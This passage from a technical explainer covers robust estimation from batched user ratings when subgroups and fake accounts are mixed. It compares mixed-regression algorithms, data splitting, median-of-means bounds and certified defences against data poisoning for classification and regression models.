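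Gradient descent separates the two subgroups after one step. At w = 0, both have an average gradient of −2, so the test keeps users from both. Keeping B's users does no harm because their average gradient is the one the algorithm needs for A. With a step size of 1/4, w moves to 0.5. The gradient is now −1.5 for A and 0 for B, so the test can reject B's users. If the chosen batch came from A, w continues towards 2, and if it came from B, w stays at 0.5.

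For the same reason, the regression vectors need not be far apart. If two subgroups have almost the same inputs and tastes, the test may never separate them, but mixing them shifts the average gradient only slightly. The test also becomes more sensitive as w approaches w*, because the residuals shrink and the clipping level falls with them. Subgroups whose ratings follow no linear rule cause no special difficulty either. At a given w, the test rejects them if their gradient differs from the target's, and otherwise their gradient is close enough for their data to be useful.

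### What the theorem guarantees

For simplicity, suppose the target subgroup makes up a share α of both the small and the medium batches. Let ε be at most 1 and let

r = min(√k, 1/(ε√α)).

Theorem 2.1 of Jain and colleagues states that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a vector within εσ of w* with high probability, given, up to constants and logarithms,

- d/(α²ε⁴) small batches of at least two samples
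- r/α medium batches of at least r/ε² samples each, as well as the chosen batch.

The table shows these quantities for d = 100, k = 16 and α = 1/16, with all constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Target error | Small batches | Medium batches | Samples per medium batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 25,600 | 64 | 4 |
| σ/2 | 409,600 | 64 | 16 |
| σ/4 | 6.6 million | 64 | 64 |

High accuracy requires many samples because the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with only 1/ε² in the final step of the algorithm by Kong and colleagues. A natural improvement would be to use the list from gradient descent to sort the small batches and then run least squares on each group, but this would again require subgroups that are far enough apart to sort.

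The theorem removes four assumptions common in earlier work on mixed regression. There can be any number of small subgroups besides the large ones we want to learn, and the small ones do not have to follow a linear model. The regression vectors do not have to be separated, and the inputs do not have to be Gaussian or have the same distribution in every subgroup.

The target subgroup must still meet the usual conditions on inputs and noise, and the variance of the inputs must have the same upper limit in every other subgroup. The proof also assumes that the noise is symmetric around zero. Replacing each pair of samples with their scaled difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (y₁ − y₂)/√2, removes the need for this assumption because the noise in the difference is always symmetric. This doubles the required batch lengths, so the smallest useful batch grows from two samples to four.

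Assuming that every source is honest allows the medium batches to be much shorter than in the method of Das and colleagues, which handles a corrupted majority. For α = 0.01 and a fixed ε, the required length falls from about 100 to about 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The assumption also reduces the number of samples needed from the target subgroup from order d/α³ to order d/α, a factor of 10,000 at the same α.

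As with the other theorems, the constants are too large for direct use. In the proof, setting the clipping level alone requires at least 64C² samples in each of several parts of the chosen batch, where C is the constant in the fourth-moment condition. For Gaussian inputs, that is 576 samples per part, and every round needs new samples.

### Simulations

Jain and colleagues also compared their algorithm with that of Kong and colleagues on simulated data, with batches much shorter than the proof requires. They used 100 features and 16 subgroups of equal size, so α was 1/16. The data had 204,800 small batches of two samples each and 256 medium batches, whose length varied from 4 to 32 samples. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

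To measure accuracy, they gave each new user the best-fitting vector on the list and calculated its mean squared error on further samples from the same user. They tested four situations:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Same standard Gaussian inputs for all, well-separated vectors | The new algorithm had a clearly lower error at every medium batch length |
| Different input covariances, with variances between 1 and 4 depending on direction | The older algorithm failed completely, while the new one still performed well |
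| Same inputs, some vectors close together | The new algorithm's advantage increased |
| 100 subgroups, of which four had a share of 1/16 and the rest 1/128 | The new algorithm's error fell as the medium batches grew; the older one could not be applied |

The first comparison is the most informative because it meets the assumptions of the older method. We would expect the failure in the second from the example with dark films. In the third, half the vectors had random entries between 9 and 11, and the other half had random entries between −11 and −9. Two vectors from the same half were therefore typically about 8 apart, although each had a length of about 100. In the fourth, the algorithm received one extra medium batch from each of the four large subgroups, so it did not have to find them by random choice.

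These experiments support the explanation of why the algorithm works, but they are weak evidence of how well it would predict real ratings. The data were simulated from the model assumed in the theory, with exactly linear relationships, independent noise, and every user belonging to a subgroup. Real tastes may vary continuously, and people choose films they expect to like, so the noise in their ratings may depend on the inputs. The simulations also used Gaussian inputs, so they did not test the claim about heavy tails.

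Data were also plentiful. Each of the 16 equal subgroups supplied about 12,800 small batches, or 25,600 samples for 100 unknown weights. If the subgroups had been labelled in advance, least squares would have had an error of only about 0.06. The experiments therefore tested whether the algorithm can sort users into subgroups, but not how well it works when a subgroup has barely enough data.

### Subgroups and fake users together

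A real service is likely to have both users with different tastes and some fake accounts. In *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020) adapted the three-step method to a flexible-set adversary, who reads all the data before choosing which users to replace. Each step tolerates a different fraction β of corrupt users. The table covers k equal, well-separated subgroups and omits constants.

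| Step | Corrupt fraction tolerated | For k = 16 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the subspace | 1/k⁴ | 0.0015 per cent |
| Grouping the medium batches | 1/k | 6 per cent |
| Final regression, to within εσ | ε/(k·log(1/ε)) | 0.3 per cent |

The limit for grouping is unavoidable, because an adversary who controls a fraction 1/k of the users could replace a whole subgroup. The subspace step is much more fragile. A fraction β of fakes can distort the estimated strengths of the k main directions by about k√β in total, while each subgroup contributes a strength of only about 1/k. The distortion is smaller than this contribution only if β is below about 1/k⁴, which is about 15 fakes among a million users with 16 subgroups. This still improved on earlier filters, which by the same analysis would tolerate only 1/k⁸, or one fake in about four billion users.

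The robust algorithm cannot use the product of two samples because of the contradictory pairs described earlier. Suppose horror fans make up a share p of the users, and let h be their average of yx. They contribute p·hhᵀ to the matrix. If an equal number of fakes supply pairs in which yx is h for one sample and −h for the other, they contribute −p·hhᵀ, which cancels the horror fans' contribution. An honest subgroup cannot do this because both of its samples have the same mean, so its expected contribution is never negative in any direction.

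Kong and colleagues instead multiply each sample by itself, which gives the matrix y²xxᵀ. This matrix is never negative in any direction, so fakes can strengthen a direction but cannot cancel it. Their filter measures how much each sample contributes to the k strongest directions and sets aside the samples with the largest and smallest contributions. If these samples raise the average contribution substantially, the filter deletes those above a random threshold and puts the rest back. Fakes with small contributions remain, but they do little damage.

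Squaring brings back the noise term, and the method avoids trouble only because Gaussian inputs make that term harmless. For uncorrelated Gaussian features with unit variance, the average of y²xxᵀ is

c·I + 2(p₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + p_k w_k w_kᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and c is a constant. The noise adds the same strength to every direction, so the strongest ones are still correct. With other inputs, the method can fail even without fakes. Suppose each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the rating depends only on the first one. Then the average of y²xxᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and reveals nothing about which feature matters, while the product of two samples would show it clearly. Robust versions of the two-sample product exist, but they need on the order of d² samples. Kong and colleagues left open whether a number proportional to d could be enough.

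They also used sum-of-squares methods to shorten the medium batches from order √k to as little as order log k. The number of medium batches needed then grows to k raised to a power of order log k, which is more than a billion for k = 100 and constants of 1.

At the other extreme, the methods that tolerate a corrupted majority already cover any mixture of subgroups and fakes. The table compares the approaches for k equal subgroups, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

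| Work | Samples in the longer batches | Inputs | Separated vectors | Fakes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, original method | √k | Same for all, thin tails | Required | None |
| Kong and colleagues, robust method | Between log k and √k | Same for all, Gaussian | Required | About 1/k⁴ |
| Jain and colleagues | √k | May differ, heavy tails allowed | Not required | None |
| Das and colleagues | k | Heavy tails allowed | Not required | Everyone outside the subgroup |
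| Diakonikolas and colleagues | k^δ for any fixed δ > 0 | Certified higher moments | Not required | Everyone outside the subgroup |

Jain and colleagues suggested that future work study the middle ground, where most users belong to honest subgroups and a moderate fraction may submit arbitrary data. A good algorithm for this case would keep the short batches and modest sample sizes of the honest setting while tolerating more than a few dishonest users.

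The closest progress is on estimating means rather than regression vectors. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) covers mixtures of honest groups in which the outliers can outnumber the smallest group. If eight honest groups each make up 10 per cent of the data and the other 20 per cent is corrupt, the adversary can invent two more groups of the same size, so the list of candidate means needs at least ten entries. The paper's algorithm keeps the list close to the minimum length and estimates each mean more accurately than methods that treat everything outside one group as corrupt. It works with single points, and there still appears to be no equivalent result for regression from batches.

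## What happens to the estimates when the data are split into disjoint random parts?

The algorithm of Jain and colleagues needs new samples in every round, so it splits the data into disjoint random parts at the start. A part made of whole batches has nearly the same share of good batches as the full collection, so its estimates are noisier but no more biased. If the samples come from unknown sources, most random groups of them will contain bad samples unless the groups are very small.

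### One part of the batches for each round

Suppose there are 1,200 batches, of which 300 are good, and the algorithm runs for 10 rounds. It randomly splits the batches into 10 parts of 120. Each part has 30 good batches on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so its good share is typically between 21 and 29 per cent. With 120,000 batches, the range would be 24.6 to 25.4 per cent. Jain and colleagues' proof for finding the subspace that contains the target's gradient needs only half the expected number of good batches in each part, which is 15 here. The chance that any of the 10 parts has fewer than 15 is well below 1 per cent.

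The data must be split at random. If a service lists its users by sign-up date and an attacker created 1,000 fake accounts in one week, a part made of consecutive users could be almost entirely fake. The attacker must also be unable to predict the split, or they could concentrate fake accounts in one part.

Splitting lets us judge an estimate on data that wasn't used to produce it. If we fit 100 weights to 200 ratings by least squares, with Gaussian features, the average squared error is about σ²/2 on those ratings but about 2σ² on new ones. The gradient is even more misleading, because at the least-squares solution its average over the 200 ratings is exactly zero, the same as its expected value at w*.

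In gradient descent, w depends on the data from earlier rounds. If the next round used the same batches, their gradients at w would not be independent draws, and the usual bounds on the error of an average would not apply. With new batches, we can treat w as fixed, so a bound for a single w is enough. We then add the failure probabilities of the rounds. Jain and colleagues allow a failure probability of δ/(5R) for each of five steps in each of R rounds, which is 0.001 for δ = 0.05 and R = 10.

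Splitting requires more data, because R rounds need R times as many batches as one round. In the theorem, this factor grows only with the logarithm of ‖w*‖/σ, but it can be considerable in practice. If the features are uncorrelated with unit variance and the step size is 1, each new w equals w* plus the error in the latest gradient estimate, so the random error of the final estimate comes only from the last part. With 10 parts, that error is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as it would be if the last round could use all the batches.

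The algorithm also splits the samples of the chosen medium batch into 2R parts. It uses R of them to set the clipping level and the other R to compare this batch with the other batches. Three rounds would need at least six samples, but the shortest medium batches in the simulations had only four. Jain and colleagues say the split makes the analysis easier but may not be necessary in practice.

### Testing on one half of a batch and estimating on the other

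In each round, the algorithm uses half of the samples in each other medium batch to compare that batch with the chosen one. If the batch passes this test, its remaining samples contribute to the gradient estimate.

Using the same samples to select users and estimate the gradient would bias the estimate. Suppose all users have identical tastes, the true gradient in some direction is 0, and each user's average gradient over the first half of their batch has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. If the chosen batch has an average of 1 and the algorithm keeps every user whose average is within 1 of that, it keeps averages between 0 and 2. Their mean approaches 0.72, not 0, as the number of users grows. The mean over the second halves of the same users' batches does approach 0, because the errors in those halves are independent of the errors that affected the selection.

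The real test's threshold is wide enough to keep all batches from the target subgroup with high probability, so the bias would be smaller than this. Using separate halves of the data removes the bias for those batches, but each average then uses half as many samples, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large.

### Why several small estimates can be safer than one large one

With heavy-tailed data, an average is usually close to the truth but occasionally far from it. Jain and colleagues therefore split the second halves into several parts and calculate one gradient estimate from each. They prove that each estimate is within some distance r of the target with probability at least 3/4.

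When the quantity being estimated is a single number, the median of these estimates is within r of the truth whenever more than half of the estimates are. The table shows how quickly this becomes likely as the number of parts grows. Its last column shows how much data, in multiples of one part, a single average would need to get the same guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality.

| Number of parts | Greatest chance that the median is off by more than r | Data needed by a single average |
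|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 15 | 1.7% | 14 |
| 25 | 0.34% | 74 |
| 41 | 0.027% | about 910 |

The median needs on the order of log(1/δ) parts to reduce the failure probability to δ, while the bound for a single average requires an amount of data on the order of 1/δ. The difference matters most for the test, which has to be right about every medium batch. With 256 medium batches, a failure rate of 1.7 per cent would mean about four wrong decisions.

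For each gradient estimate, the algorithm calculates the distances to all the others and takes their median. It then returns the estimate with the smallest median distance. Taking the median of each coordinate separately would bring back a factor that grows with the number of dimensions.

Suppose more than half of the estimates are within r of the truth. Any two of these are at most 2r apart, so each has a median distance of at most 2r. The returned estimate's median distance is no larger, so at least half of all the estimates are within 2r of it. Since more than half are within r of the truth, at least one estimate meets both conditions, and the returned estimate is therefore at most 3r from the truth.

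This method guards against errors that occur independently in different parts, but not against errors that all parts share. Every part includes samples from every batch that passed the test, so if the test accepts a batch from another subgroup, that batch shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

### Merging the sources before learning

All of this requires knowing which samples arrived together. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner who merges the batches first cannot avoid an error proportional to β. For almost any useful set of classification rules, there is a data distribution for which one rule is perfect but a fixed-set adversary can still force the error above

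β/(8(1 − β))

with probability greater than 1/20. This is 1.4 per cent for β = 0.1, and neither the number of batches nor their length affects it. If the learner keeps the batches apart, the corresponding lower bound is β/(8n), which is 0.0125 per cent for n = 100.

The proof uses a rare item with probability β/(2(1 − β)), or 5.6 per cent for β = 0.1. Suppose 10,000 users each give 100 films a thumbs up or down, and the rare item is a type of film that all honest users like. The 9,000 honest users give it about 50,000 thumbs up. The 1,000 fake users have 100,000 ratings in total, so they can give it 50,000 thumbs down. The merged data then contain about as many thumbs up as thumbs down for this type of film, and the learner can only guess. A wrong guess gives an error rate of 5.6 per cent. As with the bound for separate batches, the theorem's figure is lower partly because it also covers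 very small datasets.

A learner who knows which ratings belong to which user can count users. About 8,970 honest users have rated at least one film of this type and liked it, while at most 1,000 users disagree. Shuffling merged ratings into new groups cannot replace knowing which user gave each rating, because the new groups contain only what was already in the merged data.

### Random groups of pooled samples

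If a share g of the samples are not outliers, a random block of L samples is free of outliers with probability about g^L. *K-bMOM* (2020), which presents a robust clustering method based on medians of block averages, uses this formula to derive a limit on L. More than half of the blocks must be free of outliers, so L must be below log 2/log(1/g).

| Good samples | Chance that a group of 10 is clean | Longest group that is clean more than half the time |
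|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 68 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 6 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 2 |
| 25% | about one in a million | none |

Blocks near the size limit are also impractical because far more of them are needed. If 90 per cent of the samples are good, the bound in *K-bMOM* shows that 29 random blocks of three are enough for most blocks to be clean with 95 per cent probability. For blocks of six, the bound requires 1,516 blocks.

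With real batches, the share of clean groups doesn't depend on their length. Random grouping can even make an estimate worse than no grouping at all. Take the earlier model with one feature and one star of noise. Suppose a tenth of the data consists of very high false values, and we estimate the weight by the median of the group averages. With unlimited data, the error in stars is:

| Samples per group | Real batches, a tenth of them fake | Random groups, a tenth of the samples fake |
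|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.04 | no limit |

Averaging four samples halves the noise whether they come from a real batch or a random group. But 34 per cent of the random groups contain a false value, compared with 10 per cent of the real batches.

### What a median of block averages can guarantee

Grouping pooled samples, a method called median-of-means, is still useful when the good data are skewed or heavy-tailed, because the median of single samples can then be far from the mean. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, derived guarantees for the method against an adversary who sees all the data before corrupting it.

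Suppose a fraction ε of N samples is bad. Because the blocks are disjoint, the bad samples can affect at most εN of them, so we need more than 2εN blocks to guarantee that most are unaffected. If we use 2.5εN blocks, each with 1/(2.5ε) samples, at most 40 per cent are affected. If we ignore sampling error, the median of all block averages must then lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the block averages before the attack.

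The standard deviation of an original block average is σ divided by the square root of the block length, which is σ√(2.5ε). By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a tenth of the averages can be more than √10 times this distance above the mean, and the same holds below it. The error is therefore at most

√10 · σ√(2.5ε) = 5σ√ε.

For ε = 0.01, the blocks have 40 samples and the bound is 0.5σ. The complete guarantee of de Juan and Mazuelas, with probability 1 − δ and up to constants, is

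σ·(√(log(2/δ)/N) + √ε).

No method can achieve a better order if we know only that the variance is finite. The second term does not depend on N. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is the larger term once there are more than about 37 samples.

More data cannot reduce this term, because the number of blocks must grow in proportion to the number of bad samples, so the blocks never get larger. Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, showed that the error shrinks if the number of bad samples grows more slowly than N. If it grows as √N and the good data have thin tails, the block size can also grow as √N and the expected error falls as N^(−1/4), so a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about three.

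Laforgue and colleagues also warn against using too many blocks, since the estimate then approaches the ordinary median. The trade-off in block size limits how much the method can gain from thin tails. With blocks of L samples, skewness makes the median of the block averages differ from the mean by order σ/L. If a fraction ε of the samples is bad, they affect up to a fraction εL of the blocks, which shifts the median by order εL·σ/√L = εσ√L. The two errors are equal when L is of order ε^(−2/3), where both are of order σε^(2/3).

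De Juan and Mazuelas proved that this order is correct for distributions with Gaussian-like tails. For ε = 0.01 it gives 0.046σ, ignoring constants, compared with 0.1σ if we know only the variance. The trimmed mean can reach order ε√log(1/ε), or 0.021σ. Medians of blocks achieve order ε for a class of symmetric distributions, which have no skewness to remove.

### When the good batches are no longer a random sample

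The good batches that a flexible-set adversary leaves untouched need not be independent draws. In the example from the first section, the mean noise of the remaining honest users fell by about 0.1 stars. If we then split the users at random, the mean noise of the honest users in each part is still about 0.1 stars too low.

Even if each round uses new batches, they may not be independent of w. If the adversary can predict the split, it can calculate the value of w after the first round. It can then rewrite the data of those users in the second part whose gradients would have corrected the error.

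The guarantee for medians of blocks holds whatever the adversary knows, because its proof uses the samples as they were before the attack. Those samples were independent, and changing εN of them can alter at most εN blocks. We can apply the same idea to batches by proving a property of all the original good batches that still roughly holds after some of them are removed.

Suppose the original good batches have variance s² in some direction, and the adversary removes a fraction q of them. The average of the removed batches can be at most s√((1 − q)/q) from the overall mean, because otherwise the variance would have been larger than s². The mean of the remaining batches therefore moves by at most

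s√(q/(1 − q)).

For q = 0.1 and s = 0.5 stars, this is 0.17 stars, which is larger than the 0.1-star shift in the example.

### Bounds that hold for every w

For this argument to apply to gradients, the variance bound must hold at the w that the algorithm reaches, which depends on the data. Das and colleagues prove their bounds for every w and every direction at once. The bounds therefore hold even when w and the direction are chosen using the data, so the algorithm can use all the batches at every step without splitting them.

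Such bounds usually come from covering the possible vectors with a fine grid and making the chance of failure tiny at each grid point. For vectors of length at most 1 in 100 dimensions, 21¹⁰⁰ points, or about 10¹³², are enough to put one within 0.1 of every vector. If the errors have Gaussian tails, a bound that holds at all these points with 95 per cent probability has to allow for about 25 standard errors, compared with two for a single fixed vector. The number of samples needed to offset this grows with the logarithm of the number of points, which is proportional to the dimension d, and we need at least order d samples anyway. The calculation fails when the errors have heavy tails, which is one reason Das and colleagues clip the residuals.

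Their theorem still assumes that the good batches are independent draws. The bound of Konstantinov and colleagues against a flexible-set adversary also has to hold for every set of sources the adversary might leave untouched. This requirement adds error that shrinks with longer batches but not with more sources, because the logarithm of the number of such sets and the amount of data both grow in proportion to the number of sources.

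### Running the algorithm on a random subsample

Another remedy, based on Blanc and Valiant's equivalence theorem from the first section, is to collect far more data and run the algorithm on a random subsample.

Their lower bound comes from the task of estimating a set's size by drawing items uniformly and counting repeats, which shows why subsampling helps. If the set has 10,000 items, 300 draws contain about 4.5 matching pairs on average. An adversary who sees the draws can make the set appear enormous by deleting one item from each pair, which removes only about 1.5 per cent of the data. An adversary who has to decide in advance which items to delete cannot do this.

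Now suppose we collect 30,000 draws and use a random 300 of them. Each item appears about three times in the full data, so deleting 1.5 per cent of the draws removes few of the repeats. The 300 draws we use again contain about 4.5 matching pairs on average, and the adversary does not know which pairs these will be. Blanc and Valiant proved that some increase in sample size is unavoidable. For this task, the necessary sample grows from about the square root of the number of possible items to nearly that number.

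The general theorem requires much more data. If the original algorithm uses s data points, the new one must collect on the order of

s⁴·(ln D)²/τ⁴

points, where D is the number of values to which the adversary can change a data point, and τ is the largest allowed difference in the probability of any outcome. If the adversary can only delete data, D is 2. If it can replace a whole batch of four ratings with 100 features, and the computer stores each number in 32 bits, ln D is about 9,000. For 10,000 batches and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 10²⁸ batches before constants.

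Splitting the batches among 10 rounds does not meet the theorem's conditions, even though each part is a random subsample, because the algorithm as a whole uses all the data. The theorem would require all 10 parts together to be a tiny fraction of the batches collected. The result also depends on D being finite. Blanc and Valiant cite later work showing that the equivalence fails for a learning task with infinitely many possible data values. In that task, finitely many samples are enough if the adversary adds bad data without seeing the sample, but no finite number is enough if it sees the sample first.

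### Certified predictions from disjoint parts

The guarantees above assume that the good data follow some distribution. Splitting the data, training a separate model on each part and combining their predictions by vote can give a guarantee without that assumption. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed this method for classification in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A hash function assigns each training sample to one of k parts based only on the sample's content, so adding or removing a sample never moves the others.

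Each inserted or deleted sample can change only one model, and therefore only one vote. If 900 of 1,200 models vote for one label and 200 for the runner-up, an attacker needs to change at least 350 votes to produce a tie. The prediction therefore stays the same after any 349 insertions or deletions, and after any 350 if ties go to the current winner. Replacing a sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the data, the hash function and the training method.

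The certificate concerns whether a prediction can change, and the original prediction may have been wrong. Levine and Feizi therefore count only correct predictions when they report how large an attack half of the test images can withstand. Their results for MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, were:

| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions that half of the test images withstand |
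|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

Splitting the data into more parts raises the highest possible certificate, which is k/2 for k parts, but leaves each model with less data. On MNIST, 20 images are enough to train a model that is right about half the time, and 3,000 such models together are right 93 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, models trained on small parts disagree so often that the certificates shrink.

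Much of this loss comes from having too few labels in each part. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. Using this method with 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the classifications of half the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes several methods related to this one. Bagging, for example, trains each model on an independently drawn random subset, so its certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

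For regression, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) replaces the vote with the median of the models' predictions. Suppose 90 of 101 models predict at most four stars for a film. The median is at most four stars as long as at least 51 models predict four or fewer, so this bound holds after up to 90 − 51 = 39 changes to the training data. To certify a range, one calculates this number for both ends and takes the smaller.

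This calculation assumes that one changed sample can alter a model's prediction by any amount, which is too pessimistic for many models. If it took three changes to push any one of the 90 models above four stars, the median would withstand 119 changes. The assumption is realistic for least squares, since one bad sample can move the fit anywhere. In their experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to half of the test predictions when 1 per cent of the training data was corrupt, and up to 30 per cent when 4 per cent was.

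Assigning whole users to parts adapts the method to batches, because a rewritten account then affects only one model. The example again has 10,000 users with four ratings each, 100 independent Gaussian features and one star of noise. Each part has its own weights, fitted by least squares. The table gives estimates of how many accounts can be rewritten before the median prediction for a typical film could be more than half a star from the true value.

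| Parts | Ratings per part | Typical error of one model, in stars | Typical error of the median, in stars | Rewritten accounts withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1,905 | 0.24 | 0.06 | about 10 |
| 51 | 784 | 0.38 | 0.07 | about 20 |
| 101 | 396 | 0.58 | 0.07 | about 30 |
| 201 | 199 | 1.0 | 0.09 | about 38 |
| 301 | 133 | 1.8 | 0.13 | about 33 |

Least squares on all the ratings together would have an error of 0.05 stars, so with up to about 100 parts the protection reduces accuracy only slightly. Beyond about 200 parts, the models become so inaccurate that adding more no longer helps. Even the best number of parts tolerates only 0.4 per cent of the accounts being fake. Withstanding 1,000 fakes would require more than 2,000 parts with at most 20 ratings each, too few to fit 100 weights. The method also returns predictions but no single vector of weights, because the median of several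 linear predictions is generally not linear in the features.

Combining the models in a cleverer way may not improve this by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction needs at least s clean samples, then no method can withstand more than order N/s poisoned samples among N. If the conjecture is true and the models use their data as efficiently as possible, training on disjoint parts is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If there are 40,000 ratings and fitting the weights takes at least 100, the limit would be of order 400 bad ratings, but 1,000 fake users supply 4,000.
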